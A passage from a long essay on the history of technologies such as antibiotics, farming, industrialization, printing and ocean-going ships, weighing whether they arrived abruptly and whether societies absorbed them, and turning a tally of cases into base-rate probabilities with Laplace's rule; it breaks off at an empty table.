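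The benefits of antibiotics, like those of electric motors, depended on more than the technology. White Americans benefited more than Black Americans. A follow-up study, *The long run economic effects medical innovation and the role of opportunities* (2026), examines the later lives of children whom the drugs had protected in early life. Black Americans gained more in education and earnings if they came from less discriminatory states, and women of both races gained less than men.

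In 1937 an American company dissolved a sulfa drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as a syrup, which killed more than 100 people. The law did not require companies to show that a medicine was safe before selling it, and Congress added that requirement the next year. Lindblom's method of small corrections suits accidents like this one, because the deaths came within weeks and had a single obvious cause.

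### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming noticed in London in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but more than a decade passed before a team at Oxford University purified enough of the active substance to test it. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) gives a timeline of what followed. In February 1941, Albert Alexander, a policeman, became the Oxford team's first patient. He improved but died after the supply ran out. In March 1942, doctors used half of all the penicillin in the United States to treat one woman, Anne Miller, and by June the country had enough to treat ten people.

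Production then rose quickly. Researchers at a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, got much more penicillin by growing the mold in corn steep liquor, a by-product of corn processing, and the War Production Board organized distribution to the troops. The United States had 2.3 million doses ready for the invasion of Normandy in 1944. By June 1945, companies were making more than 646 billion units a year, enough to treat about half a million syphilis patients at the doses doctors first used. Penicillin went on general sale in American pharmacies that year.

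Penicillin reached ordinary pharmacies only about four years after the first patient in Oxford received it. The war helped because the government wanted the drug urgently and could direct companies to make it. Penicillin also fitted into existing medical practice, since a doctor could give it with a syringe without reorganizing the hospital.

AI Impacts chose syphilis to test whether penicillin's effects were equally abrupt. In the 1930s about one American in ten had the disease, according to the Cleveland Clinic. Reported cases fell by around 80 percent over fifteen years, but the largest drop, in 1944, equaled only four years of progress at the earlier rate, which is uncertain because the data begin in 1941. Records of syphilis deaths go back further and show no jump equal to ten or more years of progress between 1916 and 2015. The largest jump was equal to five years of progress and came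 around 1940, before any patient in the United States had received American-made penicillin. A national campaign of testing and treatment, which Surgeon General Thomas Parran launched in 1938, may explain some of it, but the researchers found the timing strange and suspected they had misunderstood something.

The trend was smooth partly because an earlier treatment already worked for patients who could finish it. Doctors injected compounds of arsenic and bismuth for about a year and cured more than 90 percent of those who completed the course. Perhaps only a quarter received a full dose, because the drugs were toxic and the course was so long. Penicillin cured 80 to 85 percent in about eight days, and nearly everyone could finish. Of every 100 patients who began treatment, the older drugs would have cured about 23 and penicillin about 80.

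That is a large improvement, but so were the arsenic drugs. In 1910 they began to replace mercury, which poisoned many patients and often did little for the disease. AI Impacts tentatively guesses that penicillin was not a large jump compared with the progress just before it. The Cleveland Clinic, however, thinks the arsenic drugs probably did not cure syphilis. If so, penicillin's advantage was greater than the reported cure rates imply.

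A jump was also unlikely for syphilis because it already had a drug. Bacterial infection of the heart valves killed nearly every patient before penicillin, and most survived it afterward. A measure of cures for that disease would probably show a jump, though the jump's effect on total deaths would be small.

Other bacteria became resistant to penicillin within a few years, but the one that causes syphilis has not, so penicillin is still the standard treatment for that disease. When syphilis cases surged in 2023, the immediate problem was supply. Sweeney (2024) reports in *Surge in syphilis cases leads some providers to ration penicillin* that Nashville's health department reserved its injections for pregnant women, who have no other treatment that doctors consider safe.

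### A cost that arrived slowly

Bacteria become resistant through natural selection. In a large population, a few may carry a gene that protects them, for instance by producing an enzyme that destroys the drug. Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, of which a thousand have such a gene. The drug kills the rest. If the patient's immune system does not finish off the survivors and they double every half hour, they number about a billion again after ten hours, all of them resistant. Many bacteria can also pass resistance genes to nearby bacteria, even those of other species. Each course of antibiotics therefore helps the person who takes it but makes the drug slightly less effective for everyone else. Farmers add to the problem by giving antibiotics to animals.

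Scientists knew from the start that bacteria could resist penicillin. In 1940, before the Oxford team had treated anyone, two of its members reported a bacterial enzyme that destroyed the drug. Fleming warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little penicillin would breed resistant bacteria and infect others with them. At Hammersmith Hospital in London, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found that the resistant share of staphylococci, a common cause of wound infections, rose from 14 percent in 1946 to 59 percent in 1948. Chemists responded with new drugs, including methicillin, which the enzyme could not destroy. Methicillin went on sale around 1960, and British researchers reported staphylococci resistant to it in 1961.

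*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Antimicrobial Resistance Collaborators, 2024) estimates that methicillin-resistant staphylococci caused about 57,000 deaths worldwide in 1990 and 130,000 in 2021. The estimates combine 520 million records with statistical models, and the paper uses two measures of deaths from resistance overall. The narrower one counts patients who would have survived the same infection with bacteria that the drugs could kill. By that measure, resistance killed 1.06 million people in 1990, 1.20 million in 2019 and 1.14 million in 2021. The wider one counts everyone who died of a resistant infection, including people whom a treatable infection would also have killed, and comes to 4.71 million in 2021.

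The wider count was only 163,000 deaths higher in 2019 than in 1990, because large increases and decreases nearly canceled out. In the table, sepsis means the organ failure that can follow an infection.

| What changed | Effect on yearly deaths |
|---|---|
| Larger population | +1,740,000 |
| Older population | +792,000 |
| Lower death rate from sepsis | −3,090,000 |
| More resistance among the bacteria | +675,000 |
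| Different mix of infections and bacteria | +46,000 |

Antibiotic resistance got worse, but vaccines, cleaner water and other improvements prevented far more deaths than resistance added. Deaths attributable to resistance fell by about 60 percent among children under five and rose by about 90 percent among people aged 70 and over.

The models may underestimate deaths from resistance. *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths*, published by the vaccine alliance Gavi in August 2026, describes a study of 9,496 patients who caught severe infections in 41 Asian hospitals. After adjusting for age, illness and other differences, the researchers attributed 19.8 percent of deaths to resistance, compared with 10.5 percent in earlier modeling. In the rich countries studied, resistance made little or no difference to a patient's chance of dying. The study covers only two kinds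 of hospital infection, so the ratio between the two estimates cannot be applied to the worldwide total.

### Muddling through, or a problem deferred?

Societies have muddled through, by the standard of consequences used for the other technologies. Deaths attributable to antibiotic resistance fell from 19.8 per 100,000 people in 1990 to 14.5 in 2021, doctors kept finding drugs that worked, and no health system collapsed because antibiotics failed. For comparison, infections of all kinds killed 283 of every 100,000 Americans in 1937.

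Some specialists think modern treatment is already failing. A 2026 review, *Antibiotic Resistance and the Return to a Pre-Antibiotic Era*, describes the worldwide spread of a few highly resistant bacteria as a structural failure of modern treatment. According to Shetty (2026), in *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050*, the World Health Organization reported in November 2026 that new treatments are not keeping pace with resistance. If new drugs stop replacing the old ones, earlier generations will have enjoyed the benefits of antibiotics and left later patients with resistant infections. Surgery and cancer treatment now depend on antibiotics too, so losing these drugs would cause harm that is not reflected in the death rates of 1937.

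Governments have responded slowly to antibiotic resistance. Nearly nine in ten of the 183 countries WHO surveyed in 2026 had a national plan against it, up from about four in ten in 2017, but only 42 had one that was funded, in operation and monitored, according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026). Measurement is also patchy. One in six laboratory-confirmed infections reported to WHO in 2023 was resistant, but 48 percent of countries sent in no data, according to *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025*. The poisoned syrup of 1937 led to a new law within a year, whereas the harm from resistance is spread over many hospitals and decades, and the people who overuse a drug are seldom the ones harmed.

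Small corrections may also achieve little. *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (Singer et al., 2026) compares antibiotic use with resistance in 114 countries and estimates that using 10 percent fewer antibiotics would be associated with about 38,000 fewer deaths a year, roughly 3 percent of the deaths attributable to resistance. The estimate relies on differences between countries, which may have other causes, and data from poor countries are limited.

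The GBD group expects 39.1 million deaths attributable to resistance between 2025 and 2050, reaching 1.91 million a year in 2050. A British government review had earlier forecast 10 million a year by 2050, although it also counted drug-resistant malaria and HIV. Most of the increase in the newer forecast comes from a larger and older population, while the risk of dying from resistance at any given age falls slightly. The group also estimates that better care for severe infections and wider access to antibiotics would prevent 92 million deaths by 2050, including many from non-resistant infections, and that a steady supply of new drugs against one major class of bacteria would prevent 11 million.

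These figures are better evidence of muddling through than of a deferred problem. But the forecast extends trends from 1990 to 2021, so it would give little warning if a common bacterium that no drug can treat began to spread quickly.

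## Which technologies did bring a break in history?

Farming and mechanized industry left much less of the old order in place than nuclear weapons and antibiotics, whose adopters still run in recognizable ways. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank these two changes above electricity and every other general-purpose technology, because no single later invention changed the nature of civilization as deeply. Both changes were slow, which makes it hard to treat gradual change as a kind of continuity. Other inventions, such as printing and the ocean-going ship, barely show in world totals but contributed to disasters for particular peoples.

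### Farming

People in southwest Asia began to farm about 11,500 years ago, and people in China, Mexico and several other places later did so independently. Nobody measured output then, so economists infer it from population. When farmers found a way to grow more food, more of their children survived, until the population had grown enough to eat the extra food. Better methods therefore increased the population but barely raised output per person. Economists call such an economy Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who described it in 1798. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) uses estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, which put world output per person at $467 in AD 1 and $566 in 1500.

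Population grew far more than income did. The table is based on the population figures in Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

| Period | Average growth per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000–10,000 BC | under 0.00073% | at least 95,000 years |
| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 0.037% | about 1,900 years |
| AD 1–1600 | 0.073% | about 950 years |
| 1800–1960 | 0.76% | about 90 years |
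| 1960s | 2.0% | about 35 years |

Population grew about fifty times faster after farming began than before, but still too slowly for any farmer to notice. A village of 1,000 people growing by 0.037 percent a year gains nine people in 25 years. Farming spread across Europe at roughly a kilometer a year and took more than two thousand years to get from Greece to Britain. In any one place, though, the old way of life could end within a few generations. Ancient DNA shows that farmers of mostly Anatolian ancestry almost entirely replaced Britain's hunter-gatherers.

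The change did not clearly benefit the farmers either. In *WEEK 2*, notes for a graduate course in economic history, DeLong (2026) describes people who switched from foraging to growing grain as "shorter, sicker, and more unequal". In that account, life stayed harsh for most people until at least 1500.

### Did Britain take off?

In 1960 the economist Walt Rostow described the Industrial Revolution as a "take-off", in which British growth sped up in the twenty years or so after 1783. Estimates in *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959*, by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, seemed to support this, showing rapid output growth in the early nineteenth century. In the 1980s, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley recalculated the figures and found much slower growth.

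Part of the dispute was about how much weight to give each industry. Between 1770 and 1815, British cotton output grew about 23-fold, while output in most other industries grew by 40 to 200 percent. An older index assumed that industries without data had grown as fast as the average of the rest, which doubled cotton's weight from 6 to 12 percent. If cotton grows 23-fold and everything else doubles, total output grows 3.3-fold with a cotton weight of 6 percent and 4.5-fold with a weight of 12 percent. Cotton's growth was dramatic in either case, but the industry was a small part of the economy.

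Newer data mostly support the view that growth during the Industrial Revolution was slow. In *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2019) estimates that total factor productivity grew 0.19 percent a year between 1801 and 1830, against 1.3 percent in the older estimates. Steam added only about 0.014 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 1760 to 1830. Annual output figures from Broadberry (2010) broadly fit the path Crafts and Harley found, although growth differs in some shorter periods.

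Productivity also began to grow well before the factories. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, reconstruct English productivity from 1250 to 1870 using wages and population. When land is fixed, more workers mean less land for each, so wages fall as population rises. Their simplest formula is

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population,

where α is the strength of that effect. They estimate α from the Black Death and the plagues that followed, which halved England's population and sent wages up. Any change in wages that population cannot explain must then come from productivity. By the 1630s, wages and population were back almost exactly where they had been around 1300, so productivity had not grown in three centuries. After that, wages and population rose together. Bouscasse and colleagues date the start of growth to about 1600, and estimate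 2 percent a decade until 1800 and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860.

The method assumes that employers paid workers what their labor added to output, which is a strong assumption for medieval England. If the dates are right, steam did not start modern growth, since the first useful steam engines came a century after it began.

Growth of 5 percent a decade is hard to see from one year to the next, but England's population nearly tripled between 1751 and 1851, and real wages were higher at the end of that century than at the start. In any earlier century, so many extra people would have pushed wages down toward subsistence. Coal had begun to replace wood, fodder and other energy sources that took up land, so land mattered less, and Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster growth in output to that shift. By 1851, more than half the people of England and Wales lived in towns.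 In the United States, income per person has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, according to Roodman, which has compounded to an almost thirtyfold increase.

Farming and industry brought the two largest changes on record, but neither made growth several times faster within a decade, so neither counts as abrupt by that test. A forecaster who looked only for sudden breaks would miss both. Britain muddled through industrialization and kept its parliament, courts and church, but it became a different kind of society.

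### A series of phases, or one accelerating curve?

Two simple models try to describe this history as a whole, and they lead to different expectations about the next large change.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treats history as a few long phases, each with its own steady growth rate. In the basic version, world output is a sum of terms of the form

c × 2^(t/D),

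where t is the year, D is the phase's doubling time and c is its starting size. A fast-growing term can begin so small that it makes no difference for millennia, then overtake the others. Hanson's preferred version joins an old phase x to a new phase y by the formula

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a),

in which a large a gives a sudden switch and an a near zero gives a very slow one. The best fit was 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas industry and farming helped each other.

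| Phase | Output doubles every | Became the largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

The farming economy grew about 250 times faster than the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times faster than the farming economy. If a further phase speeds up growth by a similar factor, the economy's doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to between one and two and a half weeks. Hanson thought such a change was likely within a century if the pattern holds, and suggested computers that replace most human labor as a possible cause.

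Recent growth does not fit Hanson's formula well. By the formula, world output should have been doubling every twelve or thirteen years around 2020, when the old and new phases were equal in size, but it took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. The forecast also rests on only two or three past transitions, one of which is the growth of animal brains.

The other model has no separate phases. Kremer starts from the idea that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. Kremer combines three statements:

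- Income per person is A × p^(α−1), where A is technology, p is population and α is a number below 1, so crowding lowers income.
- Population grows until income is back at subsistence, so the growth rate of p equals the growth rate of A divided by (1 − α).
- The growth rate of A is g × p, where g is inventiveness per person.

Putting the last into the second gives

growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − α).

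In Kremer's model, the population growth rate is proportional to population, so growth is faster than exponential. His data fit this well until the 1960s. The annual growth rate in percent is roughly half the population in billions. For 1800, when there were 900 million people, this rule gives about 0.5 percent, and the actual rate was 0.6. For 2020, it gives about 4 percent, but the actual rate was about 1. Kremer's explanation is that people have fewer children once they are rich, which the simplest version of the model leaves out.

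In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population data, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

Roodman's version applies to output and allows for random shocks. Its core is

growth rate = s × yᴮ,

where y is world output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. The best estimate for the period since 10,000 BC is 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. Continued from 2019, output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047. Roodman doesn't expect that to happen, since natural resources are finite, but takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. The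 model gives a poor account of those two centuries. Growth in the early Industrial Revolution was higher than it predicts, and growth since 1960 has been lower.

Philippon (2023) argues in *Additive Growth* that productivity rises by constant amounts rather than constant percentages, and that these amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Three separate increases fit neither a single take-off nor a smooth curve.

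### How good are the early numbers?

Both Hanson and Kremer rely on figures for periods without censuses. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) concluded that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel found almost no evidence that growth had been continually accelerating before the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and a one-off change in those centuries fits the evidence at least as well. Garfinkel also thought that Kremer gave too much credit to invention, since much early growth came from clearing land and from the spread of crops and animals to new places.

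An error in the population estimate for AD 1 could make growth appear to speed up when it actually slowed down. By Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.037 percent a year in the ten thousand years before AD 1 and by 0.061 percent a year from then until 1500. If there were 255 million people in AD 1 instead of 170 million, the rates would be 0.042 and 0.034 percent. An error of that size is quite possible, since one set of estimates that Roodman uses puts the uncertainty for AD 1 at 75 percent either way.

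Paul Christiano accepted this point in the discussion below Garfinkel's essay, but argued that bad data weaken the case for phases as much as the case for one accelerating curve, because the belief in distinct agricultural and industrial revolutions also comes partly from tradition. He added that a model with three phases has more adjustable parameters, so it ought to fit better. Roodman replied that growth may well speed up in episodes, but that Hanson's episodes also lead to explosive growth if they continue.

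Garfinkel's criticism of the data is convincing, but it weakens the forecasts more than the historical account. Nobody in this debate doubts that growth rose enormously between 1500 and 1950. It is uncertain whether that rise was part of a pattern that will repeat, and better statistics can only partly reduce the uncertainty because there are just two transitions to study.

### Printing and the wars of religion

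Bouscasse and colleagues list movable type, and the literacy that came with it, among the possible origins of English growth. Printing also helped to split the Western Church. Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by about 1450. When Martin Luther attacked the sale of indulgences in 1517, printers across Germany reproduced the attack within weeks, and Luther became the best-selling author of the age. Catholics and Protestants fought wars on and off until 1648. The last and worst, the Thirty Years' War, killed perhaps five to eight million people, mostly in German lands.

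The evidence that printing helped the Reformation is fairly good. In 2014 the economist Jared Rubin compared European cities and estimated that those with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Richer and more literate cities might have attracted both printers and reformers, so Rubin used distance from Mainz to predict which cities got a press early. This method works only if distance from Mainz did not affect religion in any other way, which is hard to establish for German cities.

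The evidence that printing also led to war is much weaker. The followers of Jan Hus fought a long religious war in Bohemia from 1419, before Gutenberg printed anything. China had printed books for centuries without a comparable religious split. The Thirty Years' War was also a contest between dynasties, in which Catholic France funded and then joined the Protestant side. Printing probably made the Reformation larger and harder to suppress, while rulers' ambitions probably did most to turn it into a general war. World population totals cannot settle the question. Kremer's figures show no growth between 1600 and 1650, but most of that is due to the fall of the Ming dynasty, when China lost about 20 million people.

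### Ocean-going ships and conquered peoples

Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island off from the Old World of Europe, Asia and Africa, and from one another. Kremer used this as a natural experiment. If more people produce more inventions, the largest region should have the most advanced technology when contact resumes, and the smallest the least. Around 1500 the regions stood in exactly that order:

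| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km², about 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 |

The Americas had cities and calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years before. If technology were unrelated to population, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 24. Four regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate and in the supply of animals that could be domesticated.

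Once ships could cross the oceans, these differences became deadly. In 2019 the geographer Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated that about 60 million people lived in the Americas in 1492, and that about 56 million had died by 1600. Kremer's source gives only 14 million for 1500, which Kremer notes is at the low end of the published range. The Aztec and Inca states fell within about forty years of Spain's first contact with them, and on either figure most of the people they had ruled were dead within a century. The deaths and the collapse of states each meet the test for a discontinuity.

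Ships were necessary, because without them there would have been no contact. Firearms mattered much less at first. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, of whom around a dozen carried guns. The Aztec capital fell two years later to an army made up mostly of the Aztecs' local enemies, after smallpox had swept through the city. Diseases to which Americans had no immunity caused most of the deaths, and forced labor, war and hunger made the diseases deadlier. The case that guns were important is much stronger for the nineteenth century. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, British and Egyptian troops with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 10,000 men in a morning and lost 48.

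The same voyages carried maize and potatoes to the Old World, where they probably fed a large rise in population. Kremer estimates that world population grew 0.25 percent a year in the sixteenth century, faster than in any earlier century, even though the Americas lost most of their people in those years.

### The cotton gin and slavery

Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 used wire teeth to pull the fibers of short-staple cotton from its sticky seeds. This cotton grows well inland, but cleaning it by hand had taken too long to be profitable. American output went from about 3,000 bales in 1790 to around 4 million in 1860. Over the same period, the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from 700,000 to nearly 4 million, and slaveholders moved about a million of them from the older states to the cotton lands of the Deep South, breaking up families.

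The cotton gin's part in the cotton boom is well established, since the crop could not have spread inland without a fast way to clean it. The common claim that the gin saved slavery from dying out is harder to support. The enslaved population was already growing before the gin, and it grew by about 2.5 percent a year, mostly through births. Planters on the coast had used older roller gins on long-staple cotton for years, and the demand came from Lancashire's mills, which had new machines of their own. Slavery also lasted into the 1880s in Cuba and Brazil, where it depended on sugar and coffee. But northern states were abolishing slavery when the gin appeared, and it is at least plausible that southern slaveholders would have resisted abolition less if they had grown only tobacco and rice. There is good evidence that the gin changed where enslaved people lived and what work they did, but only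 suggestive evidence that it made slavery last longer.

The textile industry improved steadily for mill owners and buyers of cheap cloth, but the same improvement could lead to enslaved families in Virginia being sold and forced to march several hundred miles.

### The handloom weavers

The machines of the Industrial Revolution at first made weavers prosperous. From the 1770s, mechanical spinning produced more cheap yarn than the existing weavers could handle. Around 1805 a cotton weaver could earn more than 20 shillings a week, but by 1830 only about 6. The number of cotton handloom weavers in Britain fell from roughly 240,000 in the 1820s to about 43,000 in 1850.

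Most of the fall in weavers' pay came before there were many power looms. Britain had about 2,400 in 1813, some 14,000 in 1820 and 55,000 in 1829. Weaving was easy to learn, so laborers, discharged soldiers and Irish migrants had crowded into the trade and driven down pay. Power looms then kept pay low. The evidence that they eventually ended the trade is very strong, but they caused only a modest part of its first twenty years of poverty. Bouscasse and colleagues similarly attribute the stagnant wages of British workers in general during this period to rapid population growth, rather than to employers keeping the gains from machinery, which is the explanation many economists have given.

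From 1811, some weavers joined the machine-breakers known as Luddites. The government sent thousands of troops against them and made breaking machines punishable by death. The machines stayed in use, and many weavers spent the rest of their working lives in a trade that paid too little to feed a family. Their grandchildren were, on average, better off than the weavers had been.

### Whose survival?

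That last fact is the usual reason for saying that Britain muddled through. This is correct about Britain, but it is a judgment made by later generations. Such judgments also tend to come from the society that had the technology first. If the ocean-going ship counts as one case, a European historian could fairly call it a slow and profitable success. Counting each people the ships reached as a separate case gives hundreds of cases, many of which end in collapse. Three of Kremer's four inhabited regions lost most of their original population after contact. Tasmania had several thousand people when British settlers arrived in 1803. The colonial government later moved the survivors to Flinders Island, where only 47 were left by 1847.

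The count of cases therefore depends on whether it covers only the countries that adopted a technology or everyone the technology affected. Since 1500, adopting countries have mostly come through, even in the cases of steam and ships. But often not everyone affected came through, and control of the technology usually separated those who did from those who didn't. Anyone who applies the adopters' base rate to their own future is assuming that they'll be among the adopters.

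## What do the cases add up to when they are counted?

Calculating a base rate requires a list of cases. *Economic Transformations* (2005), by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, lists 24 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Ten appeared before 1750 and fourteen since. Other writers have added money and AI.

In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey later set out six tests for whether a technology is general-purpose. Such a technology starts out crude and improves, has uses across most of the economy, and has no close substitute. It also develops alongside a cluster of supporting technologies, makes many later inventions possible, and usually contributes to some that change politics and society. Electricity easily passes, but the felt-tip pen fails despite its many uses because a pencil is a close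 substitute.

Other economists think the line is hard to draw. Mokyr (2006), in a review of *Economic Transformations*, wondered why the list includes ships and printing presses but leaves out the screw, which goes into almost every machine. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reject the test about substitutes, because gas and electricity competed hard for household customers in the 1930s.

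The choice of definition can change the base rate. Lasers pass all six tests, and hospitals, shops and astronomers use them, but they caused no upheaval because they fitted into the existing economy. Bekar and colleagues therefore define these technologies by how they work, and treat their effects on the whole economy as a separate question. Jovanovic and Rousseau's definition requires a long-lasting effect on the whole economy, so it would exclude lasers and make upheaval look more common than it is. The 2005 list also omits lasers, so it may already lean toward technologies that caused upheaval.

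### Thirteen technologies

The table covers eleven technologies from the 2005 list, with crops and livestock merged into farming, and adds antibiotics and nuclear weapons. The verdicts on capability and spread use the same thresholds as before. Under consequences, "absorbed" means that society muddled through with its old order largely intact, "remade slowly" means that an old way of life ended over generations, and "break" means a discontinuity, such as sudden mass death or the collapse of states. A dagger marks a verdict that researchers dispute.

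| Technology | Capability | Spread | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Steady | Slow | Remade slowly |
| Printing press | Steady† | Slow | Absorbed† |
| Three-masted ship | Steady | Slow | Break |
| Steam engine | Steady | Slow | Absorbed |
| Factory system | Steady | Slow | Remade slowly† |
| Railways | Steady | Slow | Absorbed |
| Electricity | Steady† | Slow | Absorbed |
| Automobile | Steady† | Slow | Absorbed |
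| Airplane | Jump† | Slow | Absorbed |
| Computer | Steady† | Slow | Absorbed |
| Internet | Steady | In between | Absorbed |
| Antibiotics | Steady† | Fast† | Absorbed† |
| Nuclear weapons | Jump | Slow | Absorbed† |

Most of the disputes concern capability, and they usually depend on which measure is used. The airplane brought a jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings but not in speed generally, and electricity brought a jump with the transatlantic telegraph but not with the motor. The printing press, the automobile and the computer are marked with daggers because Sempere counted printing, the automobile and the transistor as big jumps. For antibiotics, the answer depends on the disease. For early farming, "steady" is only an inference from population growth.

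Railways are a clearer case. Cave and colleagues describe how men and horses were already hauling coal along wooden rails in northeast England when engineers put steam engines on rails in the early nineteenth century. Canals had also cut transport costs sharply before then. The Bridgewater Canal, which opened fully in 1776, halved the price of coal in Manchester.

The judgments about how fast each technology spread are the most secure, and they agree with what historians conclude without counting cases. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, finds that general-purpose technologies typically transform economies, armies and politics, but very gradually and at different times in different places. Uncertain starting dates leave some doubt. Bekar and colleagues point out that few of these technologies have a single starting date: the electronic computer was clearly not general-purpose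 in 1950 and clearly was in 1990. Computers spread slowly from any plausible date, but penicillin spread fast only if measured from its first patient rather than from Fleming's discovery. The internet was in about half of American homes 18 years after 1983, its usual starting date.

The three-masted ship is the only case rated a "break", because of what happened in the Americas. For Spain or Portugal alone, the verdict would be "absorbed". Printing would also be a break if it caused the wars of religion. The verdicts on nuclear weapons and antibiotics could still change, since nobody knows how much the outcome with nuclear weapons so far has depended on luck, or how long new drugs will keep ahead of resistance. Economic historians disagree about how badly the factory system hurt workers. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, concludes that the Industrial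 Revolution is not a template for a technology that does major harm to living standards, despite what happened to the handloom weavers.

### The tally, and what happens when cases drop out

Of the thirteen technologies, eleven improved steadily in capability and two jumped. Eleven of the thirteen also spread slowly. Societies absorbed ten of the thirteen, two slowly remade the societies that adopted them, and one brought a break. Twelve therefore meet the definition of muddling through, but very little of the old order survived in the two cases where the technology slowly remade society.

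The number of capability jumps depends heavily on how the disputed cases are classified. It falls to one of the thirteen if the airplane is counted as steady, and rises to seven if every disputed "steady" case is counted as a jump. The table shows how the counts change when the most unusual cases are left out.

| Cases counted | Capability jumped | Spread slowly | Absorbed | Remade slowly | Break |
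|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 2 | 11 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Without nuclear weapons | 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Without farming | 2 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Without the factory system | 2 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Without all three | 1 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 |

Leaving nuclear weapons out of the count cuts the share of jumps from 15 percent to 8 percent. It also removes the technology most able to cause a worldwide disaster, so the record looks safer than it was. Leaving out farming and the factory system removes every case in which a technology slowly ended an old way of life. With all three left out, societies absorbed nine of the remaining ten technologies.

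There are respectable reasons for dropping each of these cases. Nuclear weapons are not general-purpose, and the evidence on early farming is thin. The Industrial Revolution can drop out of the count because of a dispute about definitions. Mokyr doubts that "factory production" is a technique, and reports that *Economic Transformations* treats steam power as a relatively minor factor in the Industrial Revolution. Someone who accepts both points has no technology left to connect with the largest economic change of modern times. But anyone who leaves out farming and industry is assuming that the next technology will be more like the automobile than like either of them.

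### From a tally to a probability

None of the 24 technologies on the 2005 list has brought a global catastrophe, in the sense of a collapse across most of the world. It would be rash to conclude that the chance for the next one is zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with the same problem by imagining someone who knows nothing about astronomy and has seen the sun rise every day so far. How confident should that person be about tomorrow? Laplace's rule of succession is that if an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it will happen in the next trial is

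(s + 1) / (n + 2).

After three sunrises in three days, the answer is 4/5, or 80 percent. The rule follows from assuming that, before the first trial, the unknown chance is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100 percent. It is equivalent to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it did not.

The rule, applied to the thirteen cases, gives a 20 percent chance (3/15) that the next technology's capability will jump and a 13 percent chance (2/15) that it will bring a break somewhere. The chance of either a break or a slow remaking is 27 percent (4/15). None of 24 cases led to a global catastrophe, so the rule gives that outcome a chance of 1/26, or about 4 percent.

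The numerator in 1/26 is the imaginary catastrophe that Laplace's rule adds, since the record contains no real one. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, in effect adds half a catastrophe and half a non-catastrophe, which gives 0.5/25, or 2 percent. Nothing in the record favors either figure. The count of zero catastrophes is also open to dispute. By the higher estimate of deaths in the Americas, ocean-going ships contributed to the deaths of roughly a tenth of humanity. If that was a global catastrophe, Laplace's rule gives 2/26, or about 8 percent.

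The rule of three answers a different question: how high could the true chance be without making the clean record very surprising? If each technology has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that *n* in a row cause none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives approximately

3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 24 technologies this is 12.5 percent, and the exact solution is 11.7 percent, so the upper limit is about 12 percent. If the true chance were that high, a record of 24 technologies without a catastrophe would turn up only one time in twenty. The shortcut works well for about thirty cases or more and exaggerates the limit for very short lists.

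Both answers depend on how scholars divide up history. Bekar and colleagues note that some scholars count only steam, electricity and, less confidently, computing as general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reproduce a scheme from the physicist and economist Robert Ayres, who grouped inventions since 1770 into five waves. The last column of the table uses the exact formula.

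| What counts as a case | Cases | Laplace's rule | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
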